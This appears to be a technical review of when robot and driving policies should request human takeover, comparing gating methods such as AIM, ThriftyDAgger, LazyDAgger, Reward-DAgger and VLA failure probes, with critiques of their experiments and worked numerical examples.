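When Cai and colleagues removed the temporal-difference loss, AIM's success rate in driving fell from 82 to 57 per cent, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's. In PVP this loss trains the policy itself, but in AIM it affects only the gate, so the drop suggests that success depends heavily on which states the gate requests help in. Using the labels as rewards gave 61 per cent. Cai and colleagues do not report how much the ablation results varied between runs.

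### What the budget counts

In the human-gated methods, every step counts as expert-involved because the expert has to watch throughout, whereas in the robot-gated methods only the steps in which the expert drives count. PVP therefore reached the budget after 2,000 steps, with about 400 expert actions to learn from, while AIM ran for 7,700 steps and collected 1,900.

This is fair if watching is as tiring as driving. Suppose watching takes a fraction $c$ of the effort of driving. PVP's expert then put in $400+1{,}600c$ units of effort, and AIM's put in 1,900. The two are nearly equal at $c=1$, but at $c=0.5$ PVP's expert put in 1,200. The count also leaves out the burden of being interrupted, which falls mainly on the expert in a robot-gated method, and it seems to leave out the steps that the expert watched during AIM's warm-up.

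The PVP in this comparison also differs slightly from the method Peng and colleagues proposed. To isolate the effect of the gate, Cai and colleagues trained every interactive method's policy by plain imitation, without PVP's use of scores to choose actions. AIM's lead over the human-gated methods is therefore good evidence that a robot-gated method can make better use of limited attention, but weak evidence that AIM chooses better moments than a person would.

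The comparison with the other robot-gated methods is cleaner, since they used about as many expert actions as AIM in the driving test. Cai and colleagues claim a 40 per cent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. The success rates fit that figure, at 82 per cent for AIM and 58 per cent for ThriftyDAgger, but the two methods used almost the same number of expert actions.

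### A gate that learns disagreement

AIM labels a policy's action +1 because it differs from the expert's, whatever the consequences. Like SafeDAgger, it therefore treats a harmless difference, such as passing the roadblock on the other side, the same as a dangerous one.

The tolerance can also hide dangerous errors. It is measured on a policy trained for only two episodes, in states where the expert had to take over, so it is likely to be large. The published algorithm sets it once and does not tighten it later. With a tolerance of 0.2, a steering difference of up to 0.45 counts as agreement, so the error of 0.04 that scrapes the car alongside the block is far too small to get a +1 label. AIM receives no signal about collisions, so the scrape itself has no effect on it.

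AIM corrects one flaw in SafeDAgger, whose labels show no disagreement until the expert would start changing lanes. AIM's temporal-difference loss can use that disagreement to raise the scores of earlier states too. But it can just as easily raise the scores of states that precede harmless disagreement.

The deviation ratio, which Cai and colleagues used to evaluate the gate, rests on the same assumption that agreement with the expert means safety.

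### How requests can fade

According to Cai and colleagues, AIM requests less help as the policy improves because its scores fall towards −1. This explanation is incomplete because the threshold is a percentile of those same scores. If every score falls by 0.8, so does the threshold, and the same states lie above it. As long as new states resemble the stored ones, about 5 per cent of them will trigger a request, however skilled the policy is. Cai and colleagues criticise ThriftyDAgger for its preset request rate, but AIM's 95th-percentile threshold sets one in much the same way.

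Requests can still fade if the policy stops visiting the highest-scoring states. Suppose the policy's store holds 4,000 states, including 300 from early training in which the car was drifting towards the block. The current policy would still get a high score in those 300. The top 5 per cent is 200 states, so the threshold lies among them. A policy that now changes lanes in time never enters such a state, so the gate makes no requests.

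This is convenient, but requests can stop while the policy still cannot handle the old states. The pause may also be temporary, because the store fills with ordinary states as the car keeps driving. Once it holds more than 6,000 states, those 300 are less than 5 per cent of the total, the threshold drops into the ordinary range, and requests should start again. The store would have held about 5,800 states by the end of the main driving test, so a longer run would be a useful check.

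Takeovers can also become shorter. If the policy already agrees with the expert when a takeover begins, the return rule ends it after a single step. The expert's share of the driving can therefore fall towards 5 per cent even if the number of requests stays the same.

On the short road with cones and a roadblock, AIM requested less help as it trained. After 2,000 training steps, it requested help only near the cones and the roadblock. After 3,000 steps, it requested help only near the cones, and after 4,000 it made no requests, while ThriftyDAgger still requested help in both places.

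The results of the main driving test are less clear. The expert drove 24 per cent of all steps with AIM and 21 per cent with ThriftyDAgger, but Cai and colleagues report that AIM's rate was the lower of the two for the first 4,000 steps. If so, either AIM relied on the expert more than ThriftyDAgger did after that point, or ThriftyDAgger's requests had also fallen to a low level.

### Do people intervene this way?

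Cai and colleagues acknowledge that no person took part in these experiments. The expert was a neural network that took over during the warm-up whenever its action differed enough from the policy's. AIM therefore learned to reproduce a rule that its designers had written into the expert, and the experiments don't show whether it could learn when a person would intervene.

Network experts are also easier to imitate. Behaviour cloning on 2,000 steps from Cai and colleagues' network succeeded in 33 per cent of test runs. In Peng and colleagues' study, which used the same MetaDrive benchmark, behaviour cloning on 30,000 steps from a person succeeded in 7 per cent. HG-DAgger reached 61 per cent with the network and under 5 per cent with a person, despite 39,000 human actions. Differences in training settings may explain part of this, but gaps this large are a reason to doubt that AIM would still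 reach 82 per cent with a human expert.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption about timing more directly. Eight people supervised a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks, over 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. For each task, the researchers trained a strong reference policy and used its Q-function to judge the robot's actions. Relative to the best available action, the robot's action was about as good in states where people took over as in states where they did not.

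Progress over several steps separated the two much better. Let $V(s)$ be the reference policy's estimate of how well things will go from state $s$. People tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress, meaning that $V(s_t)-V(s_{t-k})$, the change in $V$ over the last $k$ steps, was close to zero or negative. Their corrections were often poor, and worse on average than full demonstrations.

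The researchers then built a simulated supervisor that is more likely to step in when progress falls below a threshold, and used it to rank six learning algorithms. The ranking was identical to the one obtained with real people. A simulated supervisor that reacted to single bad actions produced a ranking less similar to the human one. The study had only eight participants, and people may behave differently when a mistake means a crash instead of a wasted attempt. Still, it is the best available evidence on the rule that AIM assumes, and it goes against that rule.

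A gate that faithfully copied these people would need a memory of recent states, which AIM lacks. It would also tend to request help after things had started to go wrong. That is acceptable when a gripper is fumbling with an object, but a car in the blocked lane appears to make good progress until it crashes, so the request could come too late.

According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), late takeovers can also make the learned policy much worse, because the demonstrations begin after the original mistake and do not show how to prevent it. The paper proposes a remedy that uses when and where each takeover happened and some information about how late it was. Spencer and colleagues make a simpler correction of the same kind by labeling the last steps before a takeover.

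### Learned takeover probability and timing

Two methods from 2026 replace AIM's score with a probability of takeover or with a direct comparison of possible controllers. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, took the first route in the driving simulator CARLA. People corrected a driving system by keyboard, and a network learned both their corrections and a takeover probability $P$. The training label for $P$ does not come from people's decisions, however. It depends on whether a hand-written risk score exceeds a threshold:

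$$0.2\,\max(0,\,d_{\min}-d)+0.4\,|e|+0.4\,\big(1-\cos(s,\hat s)\big).$$

Here $d_{\min}-d$ is how much closer the car is to the nearest obstacle than it should be, $e$ is the car's distance from the planned path, and the last term grows as the current state departs from the predicted one.

In use, $P$ does not call a person. It blends the original system's action with the action of the network that learned from people:

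$$a=P\,a_{\text{human}}+(1-P)\,a_{\text{base}}.$$

This avoids a sudden switch, but blending can fail when one action would pass the roadblock on the left and the other on the right, just as averaging an ensemble's actions can.

With LMDrive, the strongest of the three driving systems Shi and colleagues tried, the average driving score on long routes rose from 27.0 to 35.6. The score combines distance covered with a penalty for traffic violations. The car covered more of each route, but the violation part of the score, where 1 is best, worsened from 0.72 to 0.65 on long routes, though it improved on shorter ones. When they limited the human data to 1,500 frames, the driving score on long routes was 26.5, slightly below that of the original system. They suggest that $P$ becomes unreliable when there are too few takeovers to learn from.

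*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) learns from results rather than from a rule or disagreement. It trains a real robot arm by reinforcement learning, with two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back to a recorded successful path, and the other carries out a programmed plan, such as reopening the gripper and trying again. A scheduler chooses whether the policy or one of the helpers controls the arm for the next stretch of time. Its Q-function learns to predict the task reward that follows each choice, minus penalties for using a helper and for taking long. Returning control to the policy is one of the choices, so it needs no separate threshold.

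A scheduler like this could become dependent on the helpers. If they work well early on, the policy rarely gets control, so the scheduler never gets data showing that the policy has improved. Lin and colleagues therefore reserve periods in which the policy must act alone. A period counts as a pass if the arm makes enough progress along the recorded path without straying too far from it. The periods get longer after several passes in a row and shorter after a serious deviation or a safety failure. AIM has no such test, since its labels come only from states in which the expert had control.

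On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training, and its success rate without help rose from 0 to 88 per cent. Choosing between the policy and the helpers at random, with fixed probabilities, gave a final success rate of 75 per cent. On towel folding the gap was smaller, at 85 per cent against 80 per cent with random choice. Both versions kept the periods of unaided control, so the experiment does not show how much those periods contributed. Without the programmed plans, the policy learned neither task.

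Across five tasks, average success was 90 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the best earlier methods. People controlled the robot for 0.77 per cent of the training steps, but helpers or people had control for 56 per cent, so the policy was far from independent. Someone has to write the plans for each task, and the scheduler does not learn when to call a person. Human takeover remains a separate safety override, so someone still has to be ready to use it, and the 0.77 per cent does not include time spent watching.

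## Monitoring large pretrained robot policies

Most of the gates described so far are used with small policies that have each learned one task. Vision-language-action (VLA) policies are much larger, and they turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", into robot movements. Developers train them on recordings of many tasks and often fine-tune them for a particular robot. VLA policies still fail often enough to need supervision. In the real-robot tests described below, one initially completed between 20 and 75 per cent of its attempts, depending on the task.

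### Why older gates are hard to apply

An ensemble gate needs several trained copies of the policy, usually five, all running while the robot moves. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) monitored VLA policies with a network of 6.6 million parameters, which they put at about 0.2 per cent of the policy's size. That implies a policy of roughly 3.3 billion parameters, so five copies would have more than 16 billion.

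Thresholds also go out of date, because fine-tuning the policy on new demonstrations shifts the gate's uncertainty scores. In a simulated comparison for *Reward-DAgger*, Li and colleagues collected 50 new runs after every training round to recalibrate or retrain three rival gates. On a real robot they had only 20 runs per round, which made the thresholds too unstable to use, so they left those gates out.

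Some policies also cannot be inspected. A robot maker might supply a policy that returns only movements, so a gate has no access to the network's internal features or to the denoising error that *Diff-DAgger* uses to detect novelty.

### Where a gate can get its signal

Current monitors differ mainly in where they get their signal, which determines how much access to the policy they need and which mistakes they tend to miss.

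| Source of the signal | What triggers a request | Access to the policy | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera input | The scene looks unlike successful runs | None in principle | Small errors that look normal |
| Internal features | The features resemble those recorded before failures | Full | Failures unlike the recorded ones |
| Proposed actions | The policy's plans conflict, or look unlike its training data | Several samples per step, or the network itself | Confident mistakes |
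| Task progress | Estimated progress falls or stalls | None | Errors that do not slow the task |
| Contact force | The measured force differs from the expected one | A force prediction | Anything that happens before contact |

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour in *No Free Checker*. They found that signals usually provide less information about the task as they become easier to obtain and more frequent. Signals from the policy's own computations are the easiest to obtain, but they describe the policy and relate only indirectly to how the task is going.

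Novelty detectors that use camera images can flag things that are new but harmless. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) reduces this problem by looking only at pairs of objects that matter to the task, such as a gripper and a cup. In advance, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, compares moments from successful demonstrations and ranks how much each pair matters in them. While the robot is running, a novelty detector scores every pair, and a gate ignores the scores of pairs that are unimportant at that moment.

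They tested this on 178 runs of three real tasks, with misplaced objects and irrelevant items in the background. The gate flagged 58.5 per cent of the failed runs and 11.6 per cent of the successful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, was 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5. The best competing method scored 0.65. When the gate treated every pair as important, it flagged 86 per cent of failures but also 70 per cent of successes. A version that encoded the whole scene scored 0.44, worse than guessing. The policy was small and trained on 12 demonstrations per task. It needed extra outputs to estimate progress and the importance of each pair, so this version would not work with a closed VLA policy.

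Gates based on proposed actions often sample several plans from one policy instead of training several policies. One such method, STAC, compares the unused end of the previous plan with the start of the new one, on the assumption that a policy in trouble keeps changing its plans. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, STAC with ten sampled plans per step added 21 milliseconds to a 54-millisecond policy call. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) left such methods out of their real-robot tests in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* because of the delay. In their simulations with OpenVLA, a VLA policy, four methods that sampled ten actions per step had balanced accuracies between 0.57 and 0.67 on tasks absent from the gate's training data. Their own method, which uses internal features, scored 0.83.

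### Progress that drops or stalls

*Reward-DAgger* takes its signal from Robometer-4B, a model separate from the policy, so the gate works the same way even if the policy changes or cannot be inspected. Robometer-4B uses the camera images and the written instruction to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues did not retrain it for their tasks because it had already been trained on many tasks.

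The gate looks for a sudden drop in progress, as when an object slips from the gripper, and for a plateau, as when the robot keeps missing its grasp. Both rules use Spearman's rank correlation. To compute it, one replaces the scores in a time window by their ranks and correlates these with the order in time. The result, $\rho$, is 1 if progress rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step and near 0 if it has no clear direction. For $n$ different scores,

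$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a score's rank and its position in time.

Let $\phi_t$ be the estimated progress at step $t$, and let $\rho^s_t$ and $\rho^l_t$ be the correlations over a short and a long window ending at that step. The gate requests a takeover if either of these conditions holds:

$$\text{drop:}\quad \rho^s_t<\tau_s \ \text{ and }\ \max_{\text{short window}}\phi-\phi_t\ \ge\ \delta_{\min},$$

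$$\text{plateau:}\quad \rho^l_t<\tau_l.$$

Li and colleagues used $\tau_s=-0.9$, $\delta_{\min}=0.05$ and $\tau_l=0$ in all their training experiments, with windows of 75 and 225 steps. The examples below keep those thresholds but shorten the windows to four and eight scores.

| Last eight progress scores | $\rho$ of last four | Drop within last four | $\rho$ of all eight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
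| 0.20, 0.31, 0.42, 0.50, 0.61, 0.58, 0.44, 0.27 | −1.0 | 0.34 | 0.33 | Request: drop |
| 0.33, 0.36, 0.32, 0.37, 0.34, 0.31, 0.35, 0.30 | −0.4 | 0.05 | −0.38 | Request: plateau |
| 0.500, 0.540, 0.570, 0.600, 0.624, 0.622, 0.619, 0.615 | −1.0 | 0.009 | 0.76 | No request |

In the second row, the ranks are 4, 7, 3, 8, 5, 2, 6 and 1. Their squared differences from the positions 1 to 8 add up to 116, so $\rho=1-696/504=-0.38$. The third row shows why the drop rule needs a minimum size. The last four scores fall every time, but by so little that the change is probably noise.

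The plateau rule has no such minimum, so even a tiny downward trend over the whole window triggers a request. But if the estimate rises slowly while the robot is stuck, the correlation stays positive and the rule never triggers. The rule also cannot make a request until the long window is full, which takes 11.25 seconds at the simulator's 20 steps per second. The short window lasts 3.75 seconds.

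### How well the progress gate detects failure

Li and colleagues tested detection on four tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated household manipulation tasks. They recorded 200 runs per task, used 50 to train the gates that needed training, and evaluated every gate on the other 150. The progress gate's best balanced accuracy was at least 0.96 on every task, the highest of any gate. A gate that missed 4 per cent of failures and interrupted 4 per cent of successes would score 0.96.

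The figure of 0.96 was obtained with the best setting for each task, chosen from 3,600 combinations of window lengths and thresholds. To guard against overfitting, Li and colleagues chose settings on four-fifths of the runs and tested them on the rest, but a user with a new task would not have labelled runs to choose from. The test also doesn't show how well the gate detects the failures of a VLA policy, because the monitored policy was a diffusion policy trained on LIBERO, with a VLA policy serving as the expert.

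The gate also triggered later when it had to be more accurate. To reach a balanced accuracy of 0.80, it needed an average of 18 to 22 per cent of the 40-second time limit before triggering on failed runs. To reach 0.95, it needed 30 to 45 per cent, or about 12 to 18 seconds. These times count from the start of the run, so they do not measure the delay between the mistake and the request. The drop rule alone never reached 0.95 on three of the four tasks. The plateau rule alone did, but usually later than the two rules together.

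Settings tuned on one task did not transfer reliably to others, but settings tuned on three tasks did better. With the tolerance that Li and colleagues chose, average accuracy on the task left out of tuning was unchanged and requests came about 7 per cent later. The choice of tasks still mattered, since a setting tuned on one set of three lost 11 points on another task. The final setting, tuned on four tasks, changed accuracy by about one point or less on two tasks not used for tuning.

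### Training with the progress gate

Li and colleagues used this setting in all their training experiments. Once the gate triggered a takeover, the expert kept control until the end of the run, so the method has no rule for when to return control to the policy. In simulation, the policy improved on all four tasks after three rounds with 3,000 expert steps each. The progress gate produced the best final policy on two tasks and a competitive one on the other two.

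The real-robot experiments used a VLA policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, and a human expert. Each method had two rounds of 1,500 expert steps, and each policy then made 20 unaided attempts per task.

| Task | Before training | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
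| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Reward-DAgger improved the policy on every task and raised its average success rate from 49 to 64 per cent, compared with final rates of 53 per cent for ThriftyDAgger and 55 per cent for Diff-DAgger. The three methods succeeded in 51, 42 and 44 of 80 attempts respectively, so Reward-DAgger's lead could be due to chance. Robometer's training data included the same or closely related examples for three of the tasks. It had none for the basket task, but the policy improved there too, which is encouraging for use on new tasks.

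The quality of the progress model seems to matter. With the same thresholds, the final success rate was 80 per cent for stacking and 40 per cent for the marker using Robometer, but 70 and 25 per cent using RynnValue-4B. A progress model with about four billion parameters is also roughly as large as the policy it monitors. On the real robot, Li and colleagues ran the progress model only on every fourth step because of the delay.

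The measure of how well the gate used the expert's time was the success rate of the robot and expert together, divided by $1+h$, where $h$ is the share of runs with a takeover. Reward-DAgger had the highest value in 9 of 12 comparisons on the real robot. In these comparisons, a run with a takeover request counted as a success if a person judged that the task was still recoverable at the time of the request. The expert did not finish the run.

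The measure is a poor guide where failure is dangerous. A robot that always asks for help and never fails scores $1/(1+1)=0.5$, the same as one that never asks and fails half the time.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their gate reacts to failures only after they begin, which limits its use where recovery is difficult. The delay matters little if the robot drops a marker, but if it drops a glass, progress declines only once the glass is already falling.

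### Features that precede a failure

A gate with access to the policy's internal features might detect trouble earlier. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor, VLA-TuG, is a probe, a small network whose input is another network's internal features. At each step it averages the features for the two camera views and for the instruction, then joins the averages into a list of 6,144 numbers. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, turns the sequence of lists into a failure score between 0 and 1. Another output gives the likely type of failure, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object.

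SAFE, an earlier probe, was trained with every step of a failed run labelled as a failure. Podolinsky and colleagues' main idea is to label only the steps up to the moment when the mistake becomes apparent, which they find by having a vision-language model analyse the video. They leave out the later steps because a probe trained on those could simply learn what a dropped object looks like.

They then measured the share of failures the probe caught by that moment, averaged over false-request rates from 0 to 40 per cent. A perfect probe scores 100, and random guessing scores roughly 20. The first three rows below come from the simulated benchmark LIBERO-X, and the last comes from a real robot arm.

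| Tasks absent from the probe's training | VLA-TuG | SAFE, recurrent version | SAFE, simple version |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 47 | 41 | 46 |
| New skills | 39 | 30 | 24 |
| Real robot, new tasks | 26 | 25 | 20 |

On tasks from its training set, VLA-TuG scored about 68 in simulation and 48 on the real arm. Its score falls less than SAFE's on new skills, but the drop is still large, and on new real-robot tasks it barely beats guessing. In simulation, the choice of labels greatly affected the score for new skills, which fell from 39 to 22 when Podolinsky and colleagues labelled every step of a failed run as failure, and to 17 when they labelled only the steps from just before the mistake onwards.

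Park and colleagues' Hide-and-Seek probe learns to detect when a run goes wrong using only labels for whether each run succeeded. Training aims to make the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest in a successful run by a set margin. It also aims to make the average score after the sharpest rise in a failed run exceed the average before it.

On simulated tasks absent from training, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.83 with OpenVLA and 0.89 with another VLA policy, $\pi_0$, compared with 0.78 and 0.80 for the best version of SAFE. On two sets of new real-robot tasks, it reached 0.91 and 0.97. These figures aren't directly comparable with VLA-TuG's, which look far worse, because a request here counts as correct even if it comes after the failure, and the tasks and policies differ. Podolinsky and colleagues' stricter measure is more relevant for a gate that has to prevent damage.

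Probes run quickly. VLA-TuG adds about 0.12 milliseconds per step on a GPU. Park and colleagues compared their probe with a general vision-language model prompted at each step to check whether the robot had failed. The vision-language model took 2.3 seconds per step, compared with 0.001 seconds for the probe, and was less accurate (0.71 against 0.84).

Updating the policy is still a problem because fine-tuning can change its internal features. Training the VLA-TuG probe takes only about seven seconds, but it requires runs of the updated policy, including failures. The robot may have to make a few hundred attempts before the probe can be retrained.

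### Calibration on successful runs

A failure score needs a threshold, but designers often have few failed runs to help them choose one. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using only successful runs.

1. Collect $n$ successful runs that played no part in training the gate.
2. Find the highest failure score in each run.
3. Choose $\alpha$, the share of successful runs in which a false request is acceptable.
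4. Sort the highest scores and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 19 runs and a target of 10 per cent, $k=20\times0.9=18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest maximum score. If the three highest maxima are 0.58, 0.64 and 0.81, the threshold is 0.64.

This works because the maximum of one more successful run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10 per cent. With fewer than nine runs, a target of 10 per cent cannot be met, because $k$ would be larger than $n$.

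The 10 per cent applies to the whole run, whereas ThriftyDAgger's thresholds limit the share of steps with a request. Park and colleagues, like SAFE, use a threshold that varies over time, because a score that is normal late in a task may be a warning sign early on.

The guarantee limits false requests but not missed failures. If a gate's scores were pure noise, failed and successful runs would have the same distribution of maximum scores. The method would still keep false requests to 10 per cent, but the gate would miss 90 per cent of failures. The guarantee also applies only to new runs from the same policy and the same mix of tasks and conditions. Fine-tuning changes the policy, so each round weakens the guarantee unless someone collects new successful runs.

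Podolinsky and colleagues tested the simple method in 14 simulated experiments with a target of at most 20 per cent false requests. On familiar tasks, false requests averaged 19 per cent but stayed within the target in only 57 per cent of the experiments. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to the average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, so a particular set can give a threshold that is too low. On unfamiliar tasks, false requests averaged 37 per cent and stayed within the target in 21 per cent of the experiments.

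Their own calibration uses a stricter procedure, Learn-then-Test, which also needs failed runs with known failure times. It accepts a threshold only with strong statistical evidence that false requests stay below one target and timely detections stay above another. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that it cannot meet the targets.

The procedure found a threshold in 7 of the 14 experiments when the targets were at most 20 per cent false requests and at least 35 per cent timely detections. In those seven, both targets held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the limit on false requests held in five and the detection target in four. The gates caught an average of 37 per cent of failures in time on the unfamiliar tasks, and missed the rest or detected them too late. The procedure gives a more realistic picture of what a gate can do, but it can't make a weak failure score informative.

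### Unexpected contact force

When a robot pushes a plug into a socket, a misalignment of a fraction of a millimetre may be invisible to the camera but easy to feel. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, trained a policy to predict both its next movements and the forces it should meet. Fifty times a second, the gate compares the prediction $\hat F_t$ with the measured force $F_t$ and requests help if

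$$\|\hat F_t-F_t\|_1>c.$$

Each $F$ contains three forces and three torques (twisting forces), and the formula adds up the six absolute differences. Suppose the policy predicts a push of 5 along the plug and no other force. The measured push is 13, with sideways forces of 4 and 3 and torque differences that add up to 0.3. The error is $8+4+3+0.3=15.3$. The threshold for a real two-pin plug was 15, so the robot stops and a person guides the arm through the insertion.

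Across five simulated and real plugging tasks, an average of 98.8 per cent of the gate's requests were justified, and it missed no failures. For three alternatives based on the policy's movements or internal uncertainty, the averages were between 73 and 76 per cent. However, Huang and colleagues chose every threshold so that the gate would catch all failures. The perfect detection rate results from that choice and doesn't predict how well the gate would detect failures on new runs.

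The share of justified requests also depends on how often the policy fails. The policy succeeded in only 4 per cent of attempts to insert a real USB plug, so a gate that always asked for help would have been right about 96 per cent of the time. The real two-pin plug is a better test because the policy usually succeeded. On that task, all of the force gate's requests were justified, compared with 36 to 50 per cent for the alternatives. This is good evidence that force errors distinguish bad contact from good, at least on the tasks for which Huang and colleagues set the threshold.

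The trained system succeeded in 77 per cent of attempts across the five tasks, compared with 40 per cent for the best alternative. This improvement is little evidence of the gate's value, because the alternatives that learned from corrections also had 50 corrections per task. The new method differed mainly in using them to train a second network that adjusts the original policy's movements.

To apply this idea to a VLA policy, the policy would have to predict force, which most do not. The signal also arrives only after contact. Huang and colleagues limit the damage with a controller that makes the arm yield like a spring. That is suitable when a plug hits the edge of its socket, but it would not make it safe to rely on contact to detect a person.

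### Failing at the task and causing harm

A robot can make steady progress on a task while endangering someone. Suppose a robot putting a knife in a drawer swings the blade close to a person's hand. The progress score rises because the knife is getting nearer to the drawer. The movement may look just like those in successful runs, and there is no unexpected force until the blade touches the hand.

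Wan and colleagues treat task success, progress and safety as separate things that a score can indicate about a robot's behaviour. The failure labels in the VLA studies mostly concern the task. VLA-TuG's ten categories include picking up the wrong object, missing a grasp and running out of time, but none covers hitting a person or damaging equipment. A takeover for one of the listed failures may prevent harm, but the monitor cannot rank the failure by how serious that harm would be.

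Calibration on successful runs can make this worse. If the robot passed close to someone's hand in several runs and still put the knife away, those runs count as successes. Any high scores they produced raise the threshold, which makes the gate less likely to request help next time.

A safety gate therefore needs information about the hazard itself. One established approach in Wan and colleagues' survey computes every position the robot could reach and checks whether any overlaps an obstacle. This check could stop the knife before it reached the hand, even while the progress score was rising, if the robot's sensors had located the hand correctly.

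## When to take over and when to return control

A gate can detect every run that will fail and still request help at the wrong moment. When detections are counted by run, a request five metres before the roadblock, too late for any driver, counts the same as one sixty metres before it.

Timing also affects how much work the expert does and what the policy learns from a takeover. An expert who takes over early spends part of the time demonstrating things the policy can already do. One who takes over late may first have to undo a mistake, and one who returns control too early will soon be asked to take over again.

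### The cost of a takeover

For ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues define supervisor burden as

$$B = C\,(L+I),$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $I$ is the average number of expert actions in each, and $L$ is the switching delay. The delay is the time, in steps, that the expert loses in getting to the controls and later going back to other work.

Ten takeovers of 3 steps each require 30 expert actions, while three takeovers of 15 steps each require 45. With a switching delay of 20 steps, the burdens are $10\times(20+3)=230$ and $3\times(20+15)=105$, so the short takeovers impose more than twice the burden. They impose less than the long ones only when the delay is below about 2.1 steps.

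The formula leaves out the time an expert spends watching, so it understates the burden of human-gated methods. It also counts the delay only as a burden on the expert, but in a moving car the delay is also dangerous because the car keeps going until someone takes control.

### A stricter test for returning control

SafeDAgger uses the same classifier to start and end a takeover. If the classifier wrongly predicts that the policy would act like the expert, the takeover ends after a step or two, and another may follow almost immediately. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps the classifier to request takeovers but changes how control returns.

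While the expert is acting, the computer can measure the distance between the expert's action and the policy's proposal, so the classifier's prediction is no longer necessary. LazyDAgger returns control to the policy only when this distance falls below a threshold that is lower than the one for requesting takeover. The gap between the thresholds prevents small fluctuations from repeatedly switching control, just as a thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

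Suppose the request threshold is 0.10 and the return threshold is 0.025. Over six steps near the roadblock, the distance between the two actions is 0.12, 0.08, 0.11, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02. With a single threshold of 0.10 and a perfect classifier, the expert takes over at the first and third steps, for one step each. With LazyDAgger, the expert takes over once, for six steps. The burdens are $2(L+1)$ and $L+6$, so LazyDAgger's is lower if the switching delay $L$ exceeds four steps.

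During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the expert's actions, so the expert demonstrates what to do in a wider range of states near those where the robot needed help. This is fine for a simulated robot but would be unsafe for a real car near a roadblock.

On three simulated walking and running robots, with a trained network as the expert, LazyDAgger made 46 to 79 per cent fewer switches than SafeDAgger and learned policies that were at least as good. It did not always reduce the burden, because its takeovers were longer. For one robot, the burden was lower however long a switch took, but for another, it was lower only if each switch took more than 7.6 steps.

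An experiment with a real robot gives better evidence about the return rule. The robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle, with a person available to help. Its policy had learned from 20 demonstrations and did not change during the test. Both methods used the same rule for requesting help, and LazyDAgger added no noise.

| Method | Successes out of 10 | Switches in either direction | Human actions | Robot actions |
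|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | – | – | 119 |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

The difference in successes is unlikely to be luck, even with so few trials. Five of SafeDAgger's eight failures happened because the robot used up its 15 actions, often after control had returned too early. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the gate did not switch control to the expert when the policy's action was far from the expert's, a problem that a better return rule cannot fix.

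The same limit may explain why LazyDAgger did worse than SafeDAgger in ThriftyDAgger's ring experiment when help was available after training. LazyDAgger's request threshold was 0.015, compared with 0.008 for SafeDAgger, so it needed a larger predicted disagreement before it requested help.

Hoque and colleagues assume that the robot can pause while control changes hands. That is reasonable for a robot folding cloth, but a driver who takes over a fast-moving car has to start from wherever the car is at that moment.

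### Ten people supervising three robots

Hoque and colleagues tested the burden on people in a separate study of ThriftyDAgger. Ten participants, some with no experience of robotics, supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. Each participant tried four methods in random order, for 350 steps each. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime announced a request. If several robots needed help, the requests formed a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots continuously instead.

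The last column below applies the burden formula with an assumed switching delay of ten steps.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Burden at $L=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 455 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 320 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – | 304 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 258 |

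With ThriftyDAgger, robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and people took over 7.9 times, compared with 5.1 tasks and 10.6 takeovers with HG-DAgger. The standard deviations for completed tasks were about 2, so the difference is large even for a study of ten people. ThriftyDAgger also required fewer takeovers and fewer human actions than the other methods, so its burden on people was lower whatever the switching delay.

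Participants rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more mentally demanding and more frustrating than the other two methods. They found it hard to track three robots at once with HG-DAgger. SafeDAgger frustrated them because they made little progress in the card game and the robots kept requesting help in very similar states. With ThriftyDAgger, people spent about 365 seconds of a 626-second session controlling robots. HG-DAgger required their attention for the entire 793-second session, although its sessions were longer partly because displaying all three robots slowed the simulation.

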